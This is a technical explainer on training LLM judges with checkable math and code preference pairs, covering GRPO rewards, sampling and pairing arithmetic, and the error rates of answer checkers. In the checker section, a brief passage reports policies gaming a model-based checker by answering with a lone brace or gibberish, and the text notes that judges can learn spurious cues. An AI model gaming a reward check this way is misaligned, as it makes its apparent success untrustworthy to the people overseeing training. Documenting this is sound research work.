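# Building checkable preference pairs from math and code solutions to train AI judges

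## What a checkable pair is and how it trains a judge

A judge is a language model that reads a problem and one or more responses to it, reasons in text, and gives a verdict or a score. Many papers call this a generative reward model. A checkable pair is two responses to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, as determined by a program rather than a person. The program can compare the final answer to a math problem with a known answer, or run code against tests. One way to train a judge is to show it a checkable pair and reward it for picking the correct response.

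### Judges and scalar reward models

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function that takes candidates C₁ to Cₙ and returns a result R. The judge can rate one candidate response in isolation or compare two. The result can be a score, a ranking or a choice.

The most familiar use of a judge is evaluation. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text, so they do badly on open-ended tasks, where many differently worded answers would be fine. A judge can also be used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem, the judge ranks them, and the user gets the top one.

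Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which developers sample outputs from another model, called the policy, and train it to make the well-rewarded ones more likely. In the training run that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes, a judge compares every pair of the policy's sampled responses to a prompt, and the policy's reward comes from those comparisons. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using a judge for tasks that are hard to verify.

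A scalar reward model does the same jobs by reading a response and outputting a single number, without writing anything. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error that such a model missed and a judge caught by writing out its reasoning. Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost 10 dollars each, less 20 percent for bundling. The solution under review treats 10 dollars as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars instead of 34. A scalar model gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999. A judge recomputed the price of the bundle, found the error, and gave an average score of 0.0015 over many written judgments. The researchers picked this example to make their point, so it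 shows how the two kinds of model can differ, not how often they do.

Writing out the reasoning also makes judging slower. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge with a small trained scorer of 1.7 billion parameters, each supplying rewards for the same training run. The judge took 10.7 times as much judging time, partly because it is the larger model, and the policy trained on its rewards did slightly worse (0.594 against 0.643 on a science benchmark). The comparison also seems to depend on model size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but judges gained far more from growing to 32 billion.

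### One training step

Here is an invented problem. A jacket costs 80 dollars. A shop takes 25 percent off and then adds 10 percent tax to the reduced price. How much does the customer pay?

Solution A subtracts the 10 percent tax from the 25 percent discount to get 15 percent off, so the customer pays 80 × 0.85 = 68 dollars. Solution B applies the discount first, 80 × 0.75 = 60, and then adds the tax, 60 × 1.10 = 66 dollars. A program compares both final answers with the known answer, 66, and labels B correct and A incorrect.

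The judge receives the problem and both solutions, but not the label, and is told to reason first and finish with "A" or "B". In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompt the judge to write criteria, a detailed comparison and, where it helps, its own reference answer. The judge then writes several judgments of the same pair. It chooses each word partly at random, so the judgments differ, and some may end in the wrong verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five per prompt; *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports eight. Suppose the judge writes eight, six ending in B and two in A.

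Each judgment now earns a verdict reward. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call training on this single reward the dominant approach, and write it as

R = 1 if c = c\*, and 0 otherwise,

where c is the judge's verdict and c\* is the label. Six judgments get 1 and two get 0.

The next step turns these rewards into changes to the judge. A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the judge usually earns on this pair: if it nearly always gets 1, another 1 is no news. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, handles this by training a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), first for training a model to solve math problems. GRPO drops the second network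 and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. The advantage of judgment i, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. In the example the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the six correct judgments has an advantage of +0.58, and each of the two incorrect ones has −1.73.

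The update then changes the judge's weights to make judgments with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the change small, a cap removes the incentive to push the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) beyond a set range in one update, and a penalty grows as the judge drifts from a reference copy of itself. Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, so if one of the six correct judgments contains a bad argument, the update makes that argument more likely too.

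A pair helps train the judge only if the group contains both correct and incorrect judgments. If a share p of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct judgment an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)). A correct judgment therefore counts for more when it is rare. With only two of eight correct, it gets +1.73, three times its value in the example. With all eight correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero. A wrong solution that any judge would spot is therefore nearly useless as training data, even if its label is correct. To avoid such pairs, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, had their judge try each pair eight times before reinforcement learning began and kept only those it got right two to six times.

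The formula also implies that giving a wrong verdict −1 instead of 0 should hardly matter, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the change. When Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts with their 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy went from 59.2 to 59.1 percent on one benchmark, from 42.0 to 44.9 on another, and from 73.4 to 70.8 on a third. Details of the set-up may explain some of these differences, but they probably also indicate how much two runs of the same recipe can vary, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence.

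### Why math and code

The verdict reward needs a label, which is hard to get for most tasks. Two careful people may disagree about which of two cover letters is better without either being wrong. Hong and colleagues say a verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies and how rigorously it applies them. On a math or coding problem, the criterion is already set because the solution has to be correct, so only rigor can vary. They consider the plain verdict reward well suited to such tasks. On the subjective categories they tested, judges that learned from people's written reasons instead of the verdict reward did 2 to 9 percentage points better than judges trained on the verdict reward.

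Once a problem has a known answer, a program can also label many solutions to it with little extra work. Producing the known answers takes human work, though. For GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, contractors wrote the problems, other contractors re-solved them, and the team repaired or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. In a further round of checks, contractors still disagreed on 1.7 percent of the problems.

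A program can judge a math or code solution only if it has the answer key or the tests, and outside the training set there often are none. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) says that verifiable rewards "only reach tasks with a checkable answer" and describes training a judge to get past that limit. The hope is that a judge trained on problems a program can already check will also be useful on problems without a key or tests.

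There is some evidence that a judge can replace an answer key, at least in mathematics. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with rewards from a judge that had no access to reference answers. After 100 training steps, the policy solved 76.8 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 72.2 percent before training. The same policy reached 76.9 percent with rewards from the answer key and 72.8 percent with random rewards. On two smaller and harder sets, the policy trained with the judge's rewards scored higher than the one trained with the answer key on one (16.5 against 14.4 percent) and lower on the other (10.8 against 13.1 percent).

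### From verifiers to judges

The approach goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), whose OpenAI paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* introduced GSM8K. They first trained a model briefly on the 7,500 training problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each one. They labeled each of these roughly 750,000 solutions correct or incorrect purely by its final answer, and used the labeled solutions to train a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier chose one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered on its own, roughly the same gain as making the model 30 times larger.

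This verifier was a scalar reward model that scored solutions one at a time rather than in pairs. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some training solutions labeled correct reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A small verifier with a large solver worked better than a large verifier with a small solver, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of thorough checking. Results also began to fall when they used the 6-billion-parameter verifier to choose among more than 400 solutions, which they attributed to the larger pool containing wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

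Three years later, Zhang and colleagues had the verifier reason in text before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution was correct. Their judge wrote 32 such judgments per solution and averaged the results. Selecting solutions this way raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. Training the judge required written examples of good checking, which were hard to produce. If a model writes many checks and only those with the right verdict are kept, much poor reasoning survives, because a check that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues got better examples by giving the model that wrote them a correct solution to compare against.

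The verdict reward removes the need for written examples, because the judge produces its own judgments, which can be checked against the label. Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges this way in 2025, using pairs of responses to math problems and ordinary chat requests. On pairs of solutions to competition math problems, their 70-billion-parameter judge picked the correct solution 86.0 percent of the time, up from 73.1 percent before training.

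### The stages, and what the reward leaves out

Building the pairs for such a judge takes five stages, and the jacket problem went through all but the last two:

1. Sample many solutions to each problem from one or more policies.
2. Label each solution, by matching its final answer for math or by running unit tests for code.
3. Pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem.
4. Prefer incorrect solutions that are difficult to tell from correct ones.
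5. Remove cues, such as length or position, that give the label away without bearing on correctness.

Training comes next, and its reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose the judge reached one of its six correct verdicts on the jacket problem by recomputing the tax on 60 dollars, and another by choosing B because it showed more steps. Both judgments get a reward of 1 and have an advantage of +0.58, so the update makes both kinds of reasoning more likely. A judge that guesses at random would get the same reward half the time.

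A judge's verdicts can improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a judge was trained with a reward only for its verdict, its verdict accuracy rose from 72.75 to 74.93 percent, while the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria, measured against human feedback, fell from 58.62 to 54.28 percent. The test pairs were labeled by human preference rather than by a program, so the same may not hold for math and code, where the criterion is fixed and a careful check leads directly to the label. Even so, a judge trained on checkable pairs may still pick the right solution without checking either one. Its accuracy on similar pairs can't show whether it does, because accuracy, like the reward, depends only on whether the verdict is correct.

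## Sampling solutions and forming pairs

The jacket problem came with a right and a wrong solution, but a team building a training set usually starts with only the problems. It has to sample solutions from a model, so it can't decide in advance how many will be wrong. If the model solves a problem every time, there is no wrong solution to pair with a right one.

### From a problem to a pair

The team first chooses problems that a program can check and removes any that overlap with the benchmarks it will use to test the judge. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with a benchmark. Their judge, TIR-Judge, can run Python code while it reasons.

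One or more models then write n solutions to each problem. The solutions have to differ, so the team samples with some randomness. Xu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to 0.9. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, so the n solutions would be nearly identical. A team that has already trained a policy by reinforcement learning can also reuse solutions saved from that run.

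Next, a program labels each solution, and the team discards every problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Only mixed-outcome problems remain.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the jacket problem, six right and two wrong. Matching every right solution with every wrong one gives 6 × 2 = 12 pairs, but the judge would see each wrong solution six times. Teams can therefore cap the number of pairs per problem, to as few as one. Using each solution at most once would leave two pairs here.

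A cap on pairs per problem also keeps problems of middling difficulty from dominating the training set. With 100 solutions per problem, as in Cobbe and colleagues' work, a problem with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions would give 2,500 pairs without a cap, while a problem with 99 right and one wrong would give 99.

### How many pairs to expect

Let p be the chance that a sampled solution to a given problem is correct, and assume that the n solutions are independent. All n are correct with probability pⁿ and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed outcome is what is left:

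P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To count the pairs, pick one of the n solutions as the right one and one of the other n − 1 as the wrong one. There are n(n − 1) ways to do this, and each turns out to be a genuine right-wrong pair with probability p(1 − p). The expected number of pairs is therefore

E[pairs] = n(n − 1)p(1 − p).

The table gives both results for eight solutions per problem. The last column shows how many solutions a problem needs for at least a 90 percent chance of a mixed outcome.

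| Chance that a solution is correct | Problems with a mixed outcome, n = 8 | Expected pairs per problem, n = 8 | Solutions needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 14.0 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 83% | 9.0 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 2.7 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.55 | 230 |

The formulas are symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time is as likely to be kept as one it solves 95 percent of the time. Problems it solves about half the time are best for forming pairs.

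The expected number of pairs can overstate the variety in a set. At p = 0.99, a surviving problem has about seven pairs on average, but these nearly always match seven right solutions with the same wrong one. The number of surviving problems is a better guide to how many different mistakes the judge will see.

A stronger policy therefore needs harder problems or more samples. If a new version of a policy solves each problem 99 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, the team needs 4.4 times as many problems, or 41 solutions to each instead of eight, to get as many mixed-outcome problems as before. The team can avoid both by moving to problems that the new policy often fails, if it can find enough with reliable answers. It can also have a weaker model write the solutions, though that model's mistakes may be easier to spot.

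A policy's average score is a poor guide to the yield because p is specific to each problem. If a policy that averages 80 percent solves each problem 80 percent of the time, 83 percent of the problems survive. If it instead solves four-fifths of the problems every time and never solves the rest, none survive. Real policies fall between these extremes, so a team has to measure the yield on a sample of its own problems.

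The same arithmetic applies during training, because the judge learns only from pairs on which some of its verdicts are right and others wrong. If the judge picks the right solution 95 percent of the time and writes eight judgments per pair, the chance of a mix is again 34 percent. With one pair per problem and both the policy and the judge at 95 percent accuracy, only about 11 percent of the original problems would contribute to a given training step.

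### Four recipes

Published training sets differ in size by a factor of about 20. Whitehouse and colleagues built 5,000 pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, using sampled solutions that missed the known answer as the wrong ones. Another 17,000 pairs came from ordinary chat requests, which have no known answer to check against. For these, a model slightly altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original request. No program checked these labels, which rest on the assumption that answering an altered request produces a worse response to the original. Whitehouse and colleagues still reported 22,000 pairs when they presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

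*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a pool of about 420,000 pairs, of which 180,000 are checkable. Two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, wrote several solutions to each question. Both had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on that larger reasoning model's outputs. A rule-based verifier labeled each solution correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept questions with at least one of each. Such models reason at length before writing a solution, but the researchers removed this reasoning from every response. The judge therefore sees only the finished solution, without any doubts or false starts that might have pointed to the error. The other 240,000 pairs came from existing preference sets or had labels from GPT-4o.

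Xu and colleagues sampled two solutions from each of several open models. They report about 26,000 preference pairs, but that total combines three training formats: 12,450 items in which the judge compares two solutions, 12,450 in which it scores solutions one at a time, and 1,461 in which it picks from a longer list. Of the 12,450 comparisons, 5,200 come from math and general reasoning questions whose answers a program checked, and 1,500 come from instructions that a program can check, such as rules about wording or structure.

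In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on 20,000 samples. They took their math pairs from an existing set, Math-DPO-10K, and built new pairs only for knowledge questions. Two Qwen models wrote multiple answers to each of these questions, and the team kept only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The remaining samples are human preferences.

| Recipe | Source of checkable problems | Models that wrote the solutions | Solutions per problem | Pairs kept |
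|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Whitehouse and colleagues | MATH | A language model | – | 5,000, beside 17,000 chat pairs |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | WebInstruct-verified, Skywork-OR1, Big-Math-RL, DAPO-Math | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | Several | 180,000, in a pool of 420,000 |
| TIR-Judge, Xu and colleagues | MATH, DAPO-Math, WebInstruct, Loong | Open models including Qwen3-8B and 14B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B | 2 from each model | 5,200 comparisons, among 26,361 items |
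| S2J, Sun and colleagues | WebInstruct-verified, plus ready-made math pairs | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Multiple | 20,000 samples, including human preferences |

Most of these checkable pairs are about math or short-answer questions. For code, Xu and colleagues took 3,000 comparisons from existing sets instead of sampling programs and testing them.

### What the checkable pairs contribute

To measure cleanly what checkable pairs add, one would train the same judge twice, the second time replacing those pairs with an equal number of others. Two of these projects made relevant comparisons, but neither isolates the effect.

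Xu and colleagues trained versions of TIR-Judge on chat tasks only, on reasoning tasks only, and on a mixture. The single-type versions transferred poorly to other kinds of task, and the mixture generalized better. This supports mixing the two types, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs they sampled and checked, because their reasoning data also include pairs from existing preference sets. They think the narrower sets had too few prompts that called for running code, so the judge never properly learned to do it. That explanation is specific to a judge with tools, and one that only reads and writes text might respond differently.

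*Reward Reasoning Model* reports results for two judges, only one of which was trained on checkable pairs, but their scores don't show how much the pairs helped because the judges also differ more than fourfold in size. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on four sources in a 5:1:1:1 ratio. The checkable pairs were 43 percent of the pool but only an eighth of what this judge saw. The 7-billion-parameter judge was trained on the other three sources in a 5:1:1 ratio. The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) includes pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to MATH problems, and the larger judge picked the correct solution 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for the smaller one.

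The smaller judge also scored higher than Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge, which reached 86.0 percent on the same benchmark after training on 5,000 checkable pairs. So a judge can do well on math without such pairs, at least if it starts from a model that is already good at math. The starting model seems to matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter judges from another project, RM-R1, that were trained on sets of about the same size. The one that started from a DeepSeek-distilled model scored 91.2 percent on the MATH pairs, and the one that started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 74.5 percent.

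Sun and colleagues also tested the smaller *Reward Reasoning Model* judge against its starting model. On PPE's correctness pairs, which cover science, code and instruction following as well as math, the judge scored 64.6 percent and the starting model 61.0. Training therefore seems to have helped somewhat on questions with a definite right answer, even without the checkable pairs. Comparisons by training set size can easily misstate this judge's data because papers report different totals. Sun and colleagues list 112,000 pairs, which fits a 5:1:1 mixture built around 80,000 pairs from the largest source, while Xu and colleagues list 420,000, the size of the whole pool.

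Whitehouse and colleagues' results hint at transfer from math to code. Their 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 59.6 to 66.0 percent on pairs of Python solutions, though none of its checkable training pairs were code. But three-quarters of its training pairs were chat requests, some of which may well have involved programming, and any practice at judging may have helped.

### One policy or several

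Using several models to write the solutions leaves more problems with both a correct and an incorrect solution, which are needed to form a pair. Suppose four models solve a problem 95, 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time. If each writes two solutions, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect solution is 91 percent, against 34 percent for eight solutions from the best model alone. The training data also includes a wider range of mistakes, which should help if the judge later has to evaluate models that aren't represented in it.

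The drawback is that the right and wrong solutions then tend to come from different models. In this example the weakest model writes 53 percent of the wrong solutions and 16 percent of the right ones, so a judge could do better by recognizing that model's style. Pairing only solutions by the same model removes that advantage. It still leaves a 78 percent chance that at least one of the four models has written one right and one wrong solution.

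Pairs of solutions written by a single model also seem to be harder to judge. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) compares them with pairs written by two models, using problems that involve images. With short solutions, the untrained model Qwen3-VL-4B picked the correct one 71.7 percent of the time when two different models had written them, but only 58.6 percent when the same model had written both. With long solutions, the difference was smaller (59.4 against 55.8 percent). After fine-tuning on open-source data, the model did slightly better on long pairs from a single model than on long pairs from two (59.1 against 56.4 percent). When two models differ in ability, the weaker one may make cruder mistakes, so the gaps don't show that judges recognize authors.

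The best choice also depends on what the judge is for. If it will supply rewards for one policy, that policy's own solutions are the natural training data. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained judges this way, with labels from a verifier or a stronger model. They report that these judges improved the policy more than judges trained on other models' responses, and more than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that they prompted to judge but did not train. This is probably because the judge is trained on the kinds of mistakes it will later have to assess. But the policy's mistakes may change as it learns, so a team may have to sample new solutions.

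### Comparing, scoring and choosing from a list

Pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one discards most of the labels, but it ensures that blind guessing earns the reward exactly half the time. A judge could instead read one solution at a time and earn the reward when its answer of "correct" or "incorrect" matches the label. This would make problems with all eight solutions correct usable too. But if the policy is right 99 percent of the time, a judge that always answers "correct" would earn the reward 99 percent of the time without reading anything.

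Whitehouse and colleagues trained a scoring judge while keeping that balance. They split each pair, had the judge score the two solutions separately from 0 to 10, and gave a reward of 1 if the correct solution scored higher. If the correct solution scores 9, the reward is the same whether the incorrect one scores 8 or 1. The judge therefore learns to rank solutions, but the reward doesn't set a score above which a solution counts as correct. The same training would work with human preference pairs, since it uses only the order of the two solutions.

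Whitehouse and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same pairs. On PPE's correctness pairs, their 32-billion-parameter comparing judge was right 74.6 percent of the time with the solutions in one order and 74.2 percent in the other, but right in both orders only 65.2 percent of the time. The scoring judge rates each solution separately, so order doesn't affect it. It gave the correct solution the higher score in 69.3 percent of cases and gave both solutions the same score in another 13.0 percent. If each tie counts as half a success, its accuracy is 75.8 percent, about the same as the comparing judge's in either order. A judge trained on both tasks reached 76.8 percent when comparing.

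Xu and colleagues count ties as half, and in their tests judges did better when comparing responses than when scoring them. Their 8-billion-parameter judge reached 75.7 percent on the same benchmark when comparing and 70.3 percent when scoring.

Lists are the hardest format to fill. Xu and colleagues built each list from one correct solution and three to five incorrect ones, whose final answers had to differ from the correct solution's. At p = 0.5, 85 percent of problems with eight solutions have at least three wrong and one right. At p = 0.95, only 0.6 percent do, although 34 percent still have at least one of each, which is enough for a pair. This may partly explain why lists make up so little of their training set.

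The formats also require different numbers of judgments to choose the best of many solutions. With 16 solutions, scoring each one takes 16 judgments. Comparing every pair takes 120, but a knockout tournament like the one *Reward Reasoning Model* describes takes only 15, since each comparison eliminates one solution. A judge that reads lists can consider several solutions at once, provided it can keep track of them.

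Xu and colleagues tried all three formats on two years of the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Four models each wrote 16 solutions to every problem, so the judge had 240 choices to make. Taking a single solution gave the right answer in 107 cases, and a majority vote over the answers did so in 121. Their 8-billion-parameter judge reached 125 by scoring, 138 by choosing from lists and 148 by comparing. Most of the gain came from the two weaker models, whose 16 solutions more often included both right and wrong ones. On BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, comparing was again the best format for this judge, but the 4-billion-parameter version did best by scoring. Lists came last for both, perhaps because the judges had seen so few lists in training.

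## Labeling math solutions by answer matching

Answer matching compares a solution's final answer with a reference answer and ignores the reasoning. It can label a correct solution incorrect (a false reject), usually because the answer appears in an unexpected form, or label an incorrect solution correct (a false accept). Both errors end up in the preference pairs, but they are most harmful on different problems.

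### From a written solution to a label

A checker first looks for the final answer. Teams usually tell the policy to put it in a LaTeX box, and the checker reads the last box. If there is none, some checkers look for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last line. The checker then normalizes the answer by removing spaces, currency signs and formatting commands that don't affect the meaning. If the resulting text matches the reference answer exactly, the checker accepts it. Otherwise, it converts both answers to numbers and accepts a tiny difference, or uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal.

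Suppose a solution to the jacket problem ends with "66.00" in a box. The text differs from the reference answer, 66, but the numbers are equal, so the checker accepts the answer.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes answer matching for 40,000 competition problems. NVIDIA's researchers ran two checkers and gave a solution credit if either accepted it. A solution without a boxed answer got no credit, even if its answer was right.

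The table lists some cases that cause trouble. The time and angle examples come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

| Reference answer | Answer in the solution | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | False reject, if the checker compares only text |
| {1, 2, 3} | {3, 1, 2} | False reject, if order matters to the checker |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | False reject, if the checker can't convert units |
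| 3 hours | 3 | False reject, if the checker insists on units |
| π/4 | 45° | False reject, if the checker can't convert angles |
| 66 | 66, outside a box | False reject, if the checker reads only boxes |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | False accept, if the checker allows a difference of 0.01 percent |
| 68 (a mistake in the key) | 66 | False reject, and a false accept for any solution that says 68 |

Loosening a checker so that it stops rejecting correct answers can make it accept wrong ones. A checker that ignores order will accept {3, 1, 2} for {1, 2, 3}, but it may also accept the point (2, 5) when the answer is (5, 2). A checker that strips units will accept "3" for "3 hours", but it will also accept "3 minutes". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found that one checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every one it could read when the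 reference answer was 10,000 or more. The checker's tolerance was a fixed fraction of the answer, so it grew with the number.

### How often checkers err

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four math training sets. GPT-4o supplied the true labels, which agreed closely with human judgments on a sample. For solutions by a strong 32-billion-parameter model, about 99 percent or more of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers accepted only 78 to 95 percent of the right answers, depending on the checker and the problem set. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of the right answers. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers, so a checker may do worse as the policy improves.

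Xin measured false rejects without having anyone label solutions. She took about 5,000 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that can't change their value, and counted how many rewrites each of four checkers accepted. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent. Two settings of the same program, math-verify, gave different results on half of the rewrites. Most of the false rejects had little to do with mathematics. In math-verify's default setting, 93 percent came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer.

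Real solutions contain fewer of these oddities. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin ran four sets of matching rules on about 200,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. Exact text matching accepted 24.7 percent of them and the most flexible rules 26.3 percent, so exact matching missed about 6 percent of the answers the flexible rules accepted.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Of 226,000 such answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, two language models agreed that 87,000, or 38.5 percent, were right. A manual review of 200 of these found that the models had misjudged one. The checker most often rejected right answers because the solution's answer or the reference answer contained ordinary language. The 38.5 percent gives the chance that a solution labeled "incorrect" is actually right. That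 makes it more useful for building pairs than a false-reject rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejects.

A model-based checker is a language model that reads both answers and decides whether they agree. It can handle answers in unexpected forms, but it often accepts wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on MATH500 in which the rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a math reward model in another study that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones.

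The model-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested look much better. With one of the best, a small model called general-verifier, at least 98 percent of accepted answers were right on every math set. Much of this difference could come from the choice of measure, because the share of accepted answers that are right depends on how many solutions in the set are right. If 95 percent of them are, then even with the poor error rates from MATH500, 98 percent of the answers a checker accepts will be right. If only 20 percent are, the figure drops to 38 percent. A team needs to know a checker's two error rates, not just the share of accepted answers that were right on someone else's problems.

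Policies can also learn to fool a model-based checker. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, the policy began answering with a single brace or long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted. A team that reuses solutions from a reinforcement learning run should therefore relabel them with a different checker.

### How the errors reach the pairs

Let p again be the chance that a sampled solution is correct. Let α be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts, and β the false-reject rate, the share of right solutions that it rejects. Among all sampled solutions, a fraction p(1 − β) are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)α are wrong and accepted. The purity of the "correct" labels, meaning the share of them that are true, is therefore

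purity of "correct" = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

The same reasoning for rejected solutions gives

purity of "incorrect" = (1 − p)(1 − α) / ((1 − p)(1 − α) + pβ).

Take 100 solutions with p = 0.2 and α = β = 0.05. Of the 20 right solutions, the checker accepts 19 and rejects one. Of the 80 wrong ones, it accepts four and rejects 76. Matching each of the 23 accepted solutions with each of the 77 rejected ones gives 1,771 pairs:

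| | Labeled incorrect: 76 wrong solutions | Labeled incorrect: 1 right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled correct: 19 right solutions | 1,444 rightly ordered pairs | 19 pairs with two right solutions |
| Labeled correct: 4 wrong solutions | 304 pairs with two wrong solutions | 4 reversed pairs |

With a checker that errs 5 percent of the time in each direction, about 82 percent of the pairs are ordered correctly and 0.2 percent are reversed. The remaining 18 percent are uninformative because both solutions are right or both are wrong. Even a perfect judge would agree with the labels only about 91 percent of the time, because it could match the labels of uninformative pairs only by chance.

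The next table gives the share of correctly ordered pairs at other success rates. The last two columns use the error rates from MATH500 unchanged, though the rates are likely to differ at least slightly on easier and harder problems.

| Chance that a solution is correct | 5% errors in each direction | Rule-based checker (α = 0, β = 0.104) | Model-based checker (α = 0.336, β = 0.162) |
|---|---|---|---|
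| 0.80 | 82% | 71% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 91% | 57% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 97% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 99% | 11% |

False accepts do the most harm on hard problems, because nearly all the solutions are wrong. At p = 0.05, there are 19 wrong solutions for every right one, so a 5 percent false-accept rate produces about as many false "correct" labels as true ones. A checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer is therefore the safer choice for hard problems, even if it rejects many right ones. False rejects matter more on easy problems, where a few rejected right solutions can outnumber the wrong ones. This is probably part of why Xu, Li and colleagues found so many right answers among the rejects.

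Selecting difficult pairs makes the problem worse. The filter in *RightDiff* kept pairs that the judge got right two to six times out of eight. If the judge guesses on uninformative pairs, 93 percent of them will pass. If it is right 80 percent of the time on each correctly ordered pair, only half of those will pass. In the example above, the uninformative share would then grow from 18 to 29 percent. With a judge that is right 95 percent of the time, it would grow to 78 percent. The effect could be weaker in practice, because real judges may consistently prefer one solution even when both are right. Still, any pair on which a good judge gives mixed verdicts is suspect.

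How much labeling errors hurt depends on whether they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow a policy's training, while errors the policy can learn to exploit may ruin it. In one study they cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0 percent on MATH500 after training with the rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30 percent flipped. These models were learning to solve problems, not to judge solutions, but a judge could also exploit patterns in the errors. For example, if a checker rejects correct answers that end in a period, many pairs of correct solutions will have the one without the period labeled as better, and the judge can learn to prefer answers without periods.

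### When errors come in clusters

The formulas wrongly assume that, once we know whether each solution is right, the checker's errors on different solutions are independent. In Xin's study of the small Qwen model, errors on eight solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By her estimate, eight solutions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

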